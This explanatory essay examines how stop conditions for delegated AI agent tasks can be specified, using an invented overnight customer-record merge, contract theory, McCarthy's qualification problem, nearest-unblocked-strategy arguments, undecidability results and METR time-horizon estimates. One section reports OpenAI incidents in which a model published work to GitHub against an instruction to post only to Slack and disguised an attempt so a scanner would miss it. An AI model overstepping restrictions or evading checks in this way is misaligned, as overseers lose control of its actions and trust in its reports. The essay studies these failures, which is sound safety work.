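# Specifying when a delegated AI task must stop

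## What a stop condition has to do in a delegated task

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, a program trained to continue text, chooses actions and other software carries them out. People now give agents work that runs for hours, such as moving code to a new system, answering support tickets or cleaning up a database. A delegated task is one in which the agent chooses its own steps and acts without approval for each one. The delegator is the person or organisation that hands over the task and answers for the result.

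A stop condition is a rule for when a delegated task ends or pauses. Some stop conditions are simple, such as a limit on spending. Others call for judgement ("stop if something looks wrong"), so a person or a system has to monitor the task while the delegator is away. Agents need such rules more than ordinary programs do, because an agent chooses its steps as it runs, while a programmer writes a program's steps and can read them in advance.

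### The loop, and what ends it

A language model only produces text. To let it read a file or change a record, someone has to write a program around it, called the harness. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes how a harness works from the builder's side. The harness sends the model the instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which names an operation and gives its details, such as which record to merge into which. The harness checks whether the call may run and, if so, runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the model a new request. Joshi treats the tool call as only a request, which the harness may reject or hold until a person approves it.

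*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) names four necessary parts of a harness: the loop, the interface to the tools, a way to manage what text the model sees, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists deciding when execution may stop as one of the harness's jobs.

In practice, many harnesses use the model's output to decide when a task ends. Usually, a reply without a tool call ends it. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to robots that coding agents use. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) looked up the stopping rule in seventeen agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build harnesses. Thirteen rely on a signal that the model generates, three make the decision in their own code, and the documentation for one is unclear. The development kits of OpenAI and Anthropic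 both continue until the model produces output with no tool calls. Others wait for a set phrase in the text or a call to a special "final answer" tool. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage rather than at random, so the counts describe only those seventeen.

Under the no-tool-call convention, any reply from the model that contains only text is also a stop signal. In OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, such a reply sets the status of the run to "finished". Wang and colleagues point out that the software has a separate status for a run that is stuck. An agent that stops halfway to ask a question can therefore be logged as having completed its work.

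Many harnesses add a counter as a backstop. OpenHands caps a run at 500 iterations, and Joshi's harness stops at about 100 steps. A counter guarantees that the loop ends, but it doesn't show whether the work is done.

### An example: merging customer records overnight

This example and its figures are invented. A company keeps 200,000 customer records. A search has flagged about 4,000 pairs of records as suspected duplicates, meaning both records may belong to one customer. The company's data manager tells an agent to clean them up by morning. The agent can read, merge and delete records and email customers. A merge copies one record's details and orders into another, but the source record remains until it is deleted separately. After each merge, the agent emails the customer to confirm the details it kept. The whole database is backed up every night at 2 a.m.

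The work would take a person eight hours, or 7.2 seconds a pair. Suppose the agent also takes eight hours, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., and so handles 500 pairs an hour. A true duplicate needs five tool calls: two reads, a merge, a delete and an email. That comes to as many as 20,000 calls overnight. If the manager spent two seconds approving each call, the approvals alone would take just over eleven hours, longer than doing the job by hand. Delegation is worthwhile here only if most actions go through unchecked, so the manager has to rely heavily on the stop conditions.

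### Termination, interruption and pause

Termination is the end of a task under a rule set in advance. The merge task terminates when the agent has dealt with the last pair or used up its budget. An interruption is a halt or pause that a person, a monitor or another system imposes during the run, as when the manager reads a puzzled reply from a customer and presses Stop. A pause keeps the agent's place so that the task can continue, for example after a deletion is approved. An interruption can turn out to be a pause or the end of the task, and often nobody knows which at the time.

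Joshi lists the ways an agent's run can end, including normal completion, a press of Stop, the step limit, a spending cap, a safety stop and a failure that persists after retries. The harness should record exactly one of these reasons for each run, because otherwise a run that finished looks the same as one that failed. Suppose the manager finds an idle agent and 2,500 processed pairs at six in the morning. More budget will solve the problem if the budget ran out, but it may make things worse if a safety check stopped the run.

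### Five questions about any stop

Every stop raises five questions: what triggers it, who judges whether the trigger has been met, what enforces the stop, what state it leaves, and who may restart the task. The table applies these questions to three stops in the merge task.

| | The agent reports that it has finished | The run reaches its limit on tool calls | The manager presses Stop at 3 a.m. |
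|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the stop? | A reply without a tool call | A count | A customer's puzzled reply |
| Who judges the trigger? | The model | Nobody; the harness compares two numbers | The manager |
| What enforces it? | The harness, which sends no further request | The harness, which refuses the next call | The harness, together with any system still running a call |
| What state does it leave? | All pairs dealt with, if the report is true | Possibly a pair halfway through | Possibly a pair halfway through and an email on its way |
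| Who may restart the task? | Nobody needs to | The manager, with a larger limit | The manager, after finding the cause |

A stop condition needs to specify both the trigger and who judges whether it has occurred, because a well-worded trigger can still fail if the judge is poor. "Stop if two records belong to different people" names the right event, but a model that treats a father and son at the same address as one customer will not detect it and will not stop.

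A stop can fail at enforcement without anyone noticing. Joshi requires that once the harness has accepted a stop, it starts no further tools and sends no further requests to the model. In Joshi's own harness, the failure involved a tool that was already running. In a mode that runs a single task from the command line, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the message "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its changes in all three trials. This result from one harness in one mode shows that a harness can report a stop that has not happened, but it doesn't show how common the fault is. A capable agent may also work against the stop itself, which is a separate problem for agent design.

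An immediate halt can leave a task in an unsafe state. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of process plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. Software agents also need an orderly shutdown, along with a record of what was under way. Joshi's harness logs each consequential call before the tool starts. After a crash, any call without a recorded result gets a placeholder result, "outcome unknown, check before repeating". In the merge task, the next run should then check for a completed merge before it makes another.

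Restarting after a stop gets the least attention. Joshi reports that some harnesses refuse new messages after a crash until a person acknowledges the lost work. A leftover crash marker can cause the opposite fault, making a restarted harness continue work that a person had stopped on purpose, though Joshi labels this as believed rather than tested. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in seven, none of which fully sets out when operation may resume. Perez's scheme specifies what can be interrupted, who has the authority to interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts. It covers much of the same ground as the five questions, but from an institutional perspective.

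### Stopping too late and stopping too early

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, names two opposite errors. A "termination miss" is a run in which the agent keeps acting after giving its final answer. A "premature termination" is a run that ends before the agent has met the required end conditions. Both definitions concern the agent's own decision to stop, but a delegator faces the same two errors with every kind of stop, including the manager's button.

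The first problem is stopping too late. Long conversations outgrow what a model can take in, so many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks after every tool result whether the conversation has grown too long. Summaries lose information, and Joshi notes that free-form ones drop constraints. Suppose that at midnight a summary drops the manager's instruction to compare dates of birth. From then on, one in ten pairs of records the agent merges belongs to two different people.

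If a check stops the run at half past twelve, the agent has handled 250 pairs since the fault began and made 25 wrong merges. If nothing stops it before six, it has handled 3,000 pairs, made 300 wrong merges, and sent 300 emails that may show one customer's details to another. Restoring a backup can't recall those emails, and neither available copy fully repairs the records. The two o'clock copy already contains 100 of the wrong merges. The copy from the night before is clean, but restoring it at six would wipe out 28 hours of new orders and address changes.

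Now suppose that nothing is wrong, but an overcautious monitor stops the run at three, after 2,500 true duplicates. If the agent finishes each pair before it starts the next, at most one pair is half-merged and 1,500 are untouched, a nuisance that another night's work will fix. But an agent may well decide to do all the merges first, then all the deletions, then the emails. A stop after 2,500 merges then leaves 2,500 source records in place, and every order in them is in the database twice. An invoicing program that runs at four could bill those customers double. A new run that starts with a fresh search would flag the same pairs and could copy the orders again. How much damage the same stop condition does therefore depends on the sequence of steps, which the agent chose.

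Early stops also happen without a monitor. Wang and colleagues describe a run on a public benchmark of customer-service tasks in which the agent had to restore a customer's internet connection to at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the model declared the task done and the software around it stopped.

A stricter trigger reduces late stops but causes more early ones. According to *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), continuing indefinitely wastes calls and can compound risk, while stopping too early turns an unsupported intermediate state into a final answer. An escalator's emergency stop button carries similar risks. Perez recounts how, in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. But pressing the button needlessly can make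 riders fall. Stopping late and stopping early are seldom equally harmful, and in the merge task the harm from each depends on whether the agent has started sending emails and whether it works pair by pair.

### Wiener's warning

People worried about losing control of machines before AI agents existed. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, described the problem in a December 1959 lecture. *Science* published a version in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. In it, Wiener (1960) considers a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it". He argues that anyone who uses such a machine should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

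Wiener's reason is that the action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete. A working off switch does not solve this, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about his body's position.

The problem does not depend on speed. In another of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped it on any day of those six months. The manager of the merge task is in much the same position between midnight and six, because she has a working Stop button but no signal that she should press it.

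Wiener was writing about machines that learned to play checkers and might one day help run a war, and he had no evidence about anything like a modern agent. His condition is still hard for a delegator to meet. For example, "Merge the duplicates" does not specify what to do with the records of a father and son who share a name and address. If the economists who study incomplete contracts are right, no instruction written in advance will settle every such case.

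## Why a list of foreseen failures cannot be complete

If stop conditions are written as a list of what could go wrong, some harmful course of events will match none of the items, however long the manager works on the list. In the merge task, she might tell the agent to stop if two dates of birth differ, if an email bounces or if a merge returns an error. Each item covers only a specific failure that somebody thought of beforehand.

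A finite rule can still cover every case, but "do nothing" gets no records merged, and "stop if anything is unusual" depends on what the person or model applying it counts as unusual. Suppose the agent's model classifies one pair in twenty as unusual. On average, the run pauses at the twentieth pair, about two and a half minutes after it began, and waits for a manager who is asleep. Under the same rule, a model with a higher threshold classifies no pairs as unusual and keeps merging until six. A general clause therefore only moves the difficulty from the person who writes it to whoever must judge what is unusual.

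A list of failures can be complete in a small enough setting, such as tic-tac-toe, where a person could write down every position. The merge task involves customers, their families, an invoicing program and any other software that reads the database, and nobody has a list of everything these may do in one night. The claim that a list cannot be complete applies to open settings like this one, and it rests on practical grounds rather than a mathematical proof.

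### Gaps in contracts

A buyer promises $200 for a hundred pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. The contract looks complete until a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) use this example to apply to AI a long-standing finding of economics and law, that people can almost never write a contract that fixes an agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. They argue that the same is true of reward functions, the scoring rules that developers use to train some AI systems. People who write lists of stop conditions face much the same obstacles, even though such a list is not a reward function.

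One obstacle is that people do not think of everything. The manager may forget about twins, who can share a surname, an address and a date of birth and so pass every check she wrote.

Another reason is the time it takes to write clauses. Suppose one clause takes the manager half an hour to write and test, and undoing a wrong merge takes fifteen minutes. A kind of case that turns up once in 1,000 pairs, and always leads to a wrong merge, will spoil four pairs tonight and take an hour to repair, so the clause is worth writing. A kind that turns up once in 10,000 pairs will take six minutes to repair on average, so she sensibly leaves it out. But a hundred such rare kinds would together spoil about 40 pairs and take ten hours to repair, while clauses for all of them would take fifty hours to write. For a single night, leaving the gaps saves time even for a manager who could have thought of everything,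 though this calculation omits the harm from 40 emails to the wrong people.

A clause such as "stop if the two records belong to different people" is easy to write but hard to enforce, because the harness cannot observe whether they do. Economists call such a term non-contractible, meaning that the enforcer cannot observe the event or cannot verify it at a reasonable cost. Phoning each customer might settle the question, but 4,000 three-minute calls would take 200 hours. The person writing the clause therefore substitutes something the harness can check, such as whether the dates of birth differ, but that check still misses twins.

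People also leave gaps on purpose. When they expect to know more later, they may prefer to renegotiate then, or to let a third party such as a court settle the point. The manager might wait to see how many customers use two surnames before she makes a rule about them. In an overnight task, this works only if the agent stops when it reaches the gap. Otherwise it fills the gap itself, and the manager learns of its choice in the morning.

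Someone has to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the capacity to put a decision into practice. The sleeping manager has formal authority over every merge, but she lacks the information to use it, as Wiener feared, so in practice the agent decides.

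### What fills the gaps for people

Human contracts work despite their gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room before someone puts a vase in its path. The robot is rewarded for moving boxes and has no penalty for breaking vases, so it knocks the vase over. A person hired on the same terms would walk around it, because her contract also has implied terms. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or damage her reputation, and she may feel ashamed. Courts and custom determine which terms a contract implies, and both sides know this when they sign.

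An AI agent doesn't have most of this. It has its instructions, what its training taught it about how people behave, and the limits in the harness. It has no pay to dock, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that external penalties are hard to transfer to a machine. They see more promise in a counterpart to guilt, in which the system predicts whether a community would judge an action wrong and counts that judgement as a loss.

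A fixed set of norms would not be enough, because how much the vase matters depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about a vase, unless it is sacred to those same patients. The system would have to work out the norms of the place it works in. The paper presents this need as a conjecture, and it argues by analogy, with no experiment.

### The qualification problem

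Logicians met the same difficulty when they tried to write common sense down as rules. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy, a founder of AI research, asks what must be true before someone can cross a river in a rowboat. The boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. Further conditions make the rule almost impossible to apply, and "yet anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements". McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

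He illustrates it with a puzzle about ferrying three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a two-seat boat. An "inventive dunce" proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. The puzzle does not rule out a bridge, so the questioner adds that there is none, and the dunce proposes a helicopter. When told the real solution, the dunce objects that the boat may leak, or that a sea monster may swallow it. Each amendment deals with only one objection, so the dunce can raise another.

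McCarthy's remedy is to add a general clause, as in the rule that a boat can cross a river "unless something prevents it". The reasoner then assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the known facts. McCarthy calls this step circumscription and defines it precisely in logic. In ordinary logic, an extra premise never undoes a valid proof, but a new fact can overturn a conclusion reached by circumscription. Someone who learns that the boat has a leak, for example, must withdraw the conclusion that it can cross. McCarthy therefore treats circumscription in real life as a way of making conjectures.

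An agent makes the same kind of conjecture when it reads two records, finds no reason not to merge them and concludes that none exists. If the company keeps its notes on disputed accounts in another system, the agent will reach that conclusion without seeing them. McCarthy also doubts that probabilities solve the problem, because people assume a situation is normal before they have thought of sea monsters. The manager can't estimate the probability of a failure she hasn't thought of, though she may be able to estimate how often tasks of this kind fail for any reason.

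### Nearest unblocked strategy

So far the missing cases have come from the world, but an agent searching for a way to reach a goal can also produce them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described what an optimiser, a system that looks for the highest-scoring option, does when someone forbids that option. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an AI whose goal is human happiness plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. The AI turns to cocaine, and after a longer list of penalties it looks for a new drug not on the list. Later it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and then to advertise it.

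Suppose an agent maximises a score U₁, and the best option it finds is X₁. The programmers dislike X₁, so they add a penalty P₁, which is a large negative number for any option that fits the banned description and zero for everything else. The agent now maximises U₂ = U₁ + P₁. An option very like X₁ but just outside the description scores nearly as high as X₁ did and incurs no penalty, so it is likely to be the agent's next choice. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* notes that the banned behaviour was probably a high-scoring one to begin with.

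Suppose the merge agent's score is the number of flagged pairs it clears. The manager forbids merging records with different dates of birth. The agent can still clear such a pair by deleting one of the records, so she forbids deleting any record it has not merged. The agent can then merge one of the two records into the record of a stranger with the same date of birth, and delete the original. Anyone who knows what customer records are for would find this absurd, but it breaks neither rule.

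The argument holds only if the agent is searching for options that serve a goal, the setting is too rich for anyone to describe all the neighbouring options, and the goal doesn't capture exactly what people value. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition, because a player who refuses the centre square can inspect the whole board and no other square can substitute for the centre.

LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, make a related point about linear programs, in which both the quantity to maximise and the limits on it are linear. If such a problem has a finite best value, it has a best solution at a corner of the permitted region, right up against the limits. They concede that this fails for some other kinds of problem. They draw a parallel with companies, where a firm that lobbies to remove a regulation shows that the regulation was holding back its profits.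 They also argue that the number of rules needed to approximate a principle such as "do no harm" grows with the number of dimensions of action, possibly exponentially.

A commenter on the Arbital page objects that a system built to maximise an explicit goal minus a few penalties "looks totally doomed", and that reasonable people will build something else. Agents based on language models differ from the AI in the story, since nobody writes down a formula for everything these agents pursue. The objection therefore weakens the claim that evasion is inevitable, but it doesn't show that a persistent agent will stop when a route is blocked.

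Arbital recommends listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. A manager who permits merges only when name, address, email and date of birth all agree rules out many ways to fail at once. But a permitted merge can still do harm in circumstances she did not foresee, such as when an invoicing program runs between the merge and the deletion.

### What computability theory proves

Some writers go further and claim that mathematics rules out any reliable check for harm. Their argument starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to checking for harm.

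1. Suppose that a perfect halting checker exists. Write a program that asks the checker about itself and then does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and halting if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer is wrong, so no such checker can exist.
2. Now suppose that a perfect harm checker exists, which can tell for every program and input whether running them will harm people.
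3. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and then carries out an action known to be harmful.
4. The new program does harm only if T halts, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful action.
5. The harm checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T halts. That would solve the halting problem, so no perfect harm checker exists either.

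Harm is one instance of a general result. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no procedure can decide, for all programs, any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks. To apply their proof to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that the machine could run any program on inputs as complex as the state of the world.

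The impossibility result depends largely on the requirement that a checker work for "all programs". *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that engineers ask about one particular program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. Developers could also build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. The reply adds that a system may remain hard to predict in practice even when no theorem rules out prediction. Alfonseca and colleagues accept part of this. They note that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, for instance in train scheduling, but doubt that such methods would extend to a superintelligence. They also allow for approximate checkers with a small but positive error rate.

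A step cap of the kind many harnesses already have removes the original obstacle, because it makes any program halt. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) builds on this. A single reply from a language model always ends, since the software limits its length. An agent loop removes that guarantee because it may call the model again indefinitely, and a counter over the whole run restores it. The paper also proposes a score of the form U = R − C, where R is the reward for the state reached and C is a penalty that rises with running time until it exceeds any possible reward. The score works only if the agent acts on it, whereas a counter in the harness works whatever the agent's goals are.

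If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed size, someone could in principle test every input. But a customer record of just 100 characters, at eight bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible contents, which is far too many to test. Melo and colleagues accept that halting makes exhaustive testing possible but not practical, and that a machine can always halt and still do harm. They instead suggest a filter that checks each output as it appears and replaces a bad one with a harmless default.

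*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint by Gumbau Mezquita (2026), responds to the point that real computers are finite. It relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure, to claim that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI over all finite hardware configurations. A delegator, however, has only one agent on one configuration, with a step cap.

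The manager also has to define harm, a problem the theorems don't address. The proof about harm takes a harmful action as given and concerns whether a program will reach it. The filter that Melo and colleagues propose likewise needs a "judge function" to tell good outputs from bad, and they name defining that function as the main practical difficulty. Even with a perfect checker, the manager would have to say what counts as harm, which she tries to do with her list.

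### A model told to post only to Slack

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a failure of this kind in one of the company's own models, which was built to work alone for very long periods. Staff were testing the model on a public benchmark that asks entrants to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The benchmark's own instructions ask entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed those instructions and published its work there, getting past restrictions meant to keep it away from outside systems.

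The instruction had no gap, since "only to Slack" plainly excludes GitHub. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured how this model would behave. Earlier models had given up on posting publicly when they met a restriction. The test had worked partly because of this, but nobody had written it down as a condition. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries cite it.

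In another incident, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model disguised the attempt so that the scanner would not recognise it, and wrote in its comments that it was doing this to get round the check. This is close to the nearest unblocked strategy in a working language model. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that reviews whole runs. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour. The post describes a few incidents, chosen by the company that built the model, and does not report how often they occur.

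### Can common sense fill the gaps?

The robot with the vase was guided only by its reward, but a modern language model was trained on a great deal of text about vases, customers, fathers and sons. If told to merge duplicate records, it may well keep a father's and son's separate, even without a clause about families. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, agree that language models pick up many signals about norms and values in training. LaCroix and Bengio go further, arguing that knowledge a network learns from examples works better than explicit rules for anything people grasp by intuition. Their evidence is the success of neural networks in fields such as translation, where Google's output improved sharply after the company adopted them. They extend the argument to moral behaviour by analogy and do not test it there.

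This is a good reason to let the model's judgement supplement the list. Judgement deals with many cases that are rare for the manager but familiar to people in general, such as the twins. But it cannot supply facts specific to one company, and the model will not have read that this firm's invoicing program runs at four. Common sense might lead the model to ask, but that only helps if someone is awake to answer.

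Training has limits too. Stanczak and colleagues note that the values used to train a model come from a finite set of scenarios, and that the meaning of a word such as "harmful" depends on context. Recommending a bar, for example, is ordinary advice in some countries but bad advice where alcohol is prohibited. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and trained its new model to do better.

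Knowing what a rule is for also doesn't guarantee compliance. The model that disguised its attempt knew that it was evading a check. People have the common sense that the robot lacked, but some of them still look for the nearest legal substitute when a profitable practice becomes illegal.

If the model's common sense catches nine in ten of the roughly 40 pairs that the manager's list does not cover, it sets 36 aside and merges the other four. That is much better than 40 wrong merges, but four emails still go to the wrong people, and no stop condition fires. The manager will not know which four, or whether the model caught nine in ten, until customers start to write back.

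## Estimating how failures grow with the length and complexity of a task

People can estimate how often tasks of a given size fail without knowing how they will fail. A task gets bigger when it has more steps, when more conditions can affect one another, or when more agents work on it. Each case needs different arithmetic, and the merge task only partly meets the assumptions behind it.

### Steps, conditions and agents

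Suppose each of the agent's tool calls has a 99.9% chance of being right. The chance that two calls are both right is 0.999 × 0.999, and the chance that 400 calls are all right is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%. At five calls a pair, 400 calls cover only 80 pairs, which take the agent less than ten minutes. Over all 20,000 calls, the agent would make 20 mistakes on average, and its chance of making none is about two in a billion.

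This multiplication assumes that mistakes are independent, but they may cluster, for example when an agent misreads an instruction and keeps acting on the misreading. If mistakes come in runs of ten, the same average rate gives a 96% chance of getting through 400 calls without a mistake, but each run does ten times the damage of a single mistake.

The calculation also assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake and that one mistake makes the whole task fail. The second assumption suits tasks like moving code to a new system, where later steps build on earlier ones. But a wrong merge usually doesn't affect the other 3,999 pairs, so the average of 20 mistakes is more useful to the manager than the chance of a night without any.

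The number of possible combinations of conditions grows faster than the number of steps. Two records may or may not share a surname, have an order in progress or lack a date of birth. Twenty yes-or-no conditions like these form 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of answers. A night's 4,000 pairs of records can cover at most 0.4% of those combinations. At half an hour per clause, the manager would need 95 hours to write one for each pair of conditions.

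All million combinations need to be considered separately only if any condition can change the effect of any other. If the 20 conditions fall into five groups of four, and only conditions in the same group interact, then 5 × 2⁴ = 80 cases cover everything. The total also doesn't show how many combinations are harmful, which could be three or half a million.

The manager could finish in an hour by running eight agents side by side. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and the agents in any pair may interfere with each other. Say records A, B and C belong to one customer, and the search flagged A with B and B with C. One agent merges B into C. Before it deletes B, another agent merges A into B and deletes A. The first agent then deletes B, and A's orders are lost even though both agents followed their instructions. The manager can prevent this by giving one agent all the records that may belong to the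 same customer.

Agents built on the same model may also tend to miss the same errors. When two agents check the same merge and each misses one error in ten, both miss only one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but the second check adds nothing if they miss the same errors.

### A half-life for agents

The manager is unlikely to know the failure rate of a single tool call. She could start from success rates on whole tasks, which METR, a non-profit, measures for software work. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended.

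Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple formula for other lengths. Assume that the hazard rate is constant, so that an agent which has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. The chance of getting through two stretches of work is then the chance of getting through one times the chance of getting through the other. Write S(t) for the chance of success on a task of length t, and T₅₀ for the 50% horizon. Each further T₅₀ of work halves the chance, so

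S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, which is why Ord calls the horizon a half-life. An agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at an eight-hour task with probability 2^(−8/16), or about 71%. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

Solving for t gives the length of the longest task that meets a required success rate p, which is T₅₀ × ln p ÷ ln 0.5. For 80% reliability, this is about a third of the horizon, or five hours in the example. For 99%, it is about a seventieth, or 14 minutes. An agent would need a horizon of about 550 hours to complete an eight-hour task 99% of the time.

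Ord plotted his curve over METR's results for six agents on 170 tasks. He judged that his curve, which has one adjustable parameter, fitted about as well as METR's, which has two, but he did not compare them formally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From this, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15.

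The merge job doesn't fit this scheme neatly. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because they could be divided among many people. By that rule, the manager has 4,000 tasks of 7.2 seconds each. Dividing the job this way makes a great deal of difference under some formulas but none under Ord's, since a 71% chance of getting every pair right works out at about one wrong pair every three nights.

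METR's horizon also gives a rate of unfinished or incorrect work, while the manager is worried about harmful failures. An agent that gives up and says so fails a METR task, but it would do little harm in the merge job. An agent that merges every true duplicate and also emails a stranger might pass an automatic check of the finished records. The rate of harmful failures could therefore be higher or lower than the rate the horizon gives.

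### Where METR's horizons stand

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. To estimate a time horizon, METR needs both tasks that the agent fails and tasks that it completes. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 take a person eight hours or longer.

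The estimates had become imprecise before then. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so there was little left to set an upper limit on the estimate. Under Ord's formula, the chance of success on an eight-hour task is 33% with a 5-hour horizon and 92% with a 66-hour horizon.

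The task lengths are uncertain as well. In a March note, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noise in them could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried. The horizon of any single model, which the manager needs, is therefore much less certain than the trend.

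METR has since extended its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

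Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a horizon measured in one field may not apply to another. In a note on limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. An agent with a 16-hour horizon on code might therefore have a horizon of only about 10 to 24 minutes when it has to use the customer database by clicking through screens.

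Work inside a company may be harder still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, compared with four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's benchmark. If 16 minutes is right and the hazard rate is constant, an eight-hour task succeeds with probability 0.8³⁰, or about one time in 800. Naam is a commentator arguing against forecasts of fast progress, and he adjusted the OpenAI figure himself to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Even so, a manager who starts from a coding benchmark could badly misjudge her own task, whichever formula she uses.

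### The dispute over falling hazard rates

With a constant hazard rate, an agent that has worked well for seven hours is as likely to fail in the eighth as it was in the first. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last, drops that assumption:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k).

If k is 1, this is Ord's formula. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton (2026) fitted the curve to METR's data and found k below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. He took this to mean that agents overcome problems as they work, and that people do so better.

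In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. The change has its largest effect far from the 50% horizon. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and k = 0.6, the success rate on an eight-hour task falls only from 71% to 63%, but the 99% horizon falls from 14 minutes to 50 seconds. For 4,000 separate tasks of 7.2 seconds each, the declining rate predicts about 13 wrong pairs a night, while the constant rate predicts one every three nights.

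The 13 isn't reliable either. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's and found that each fitted better for seven models. Yet Ord notes that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and he calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Short tasks also pose a problem, because Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones.

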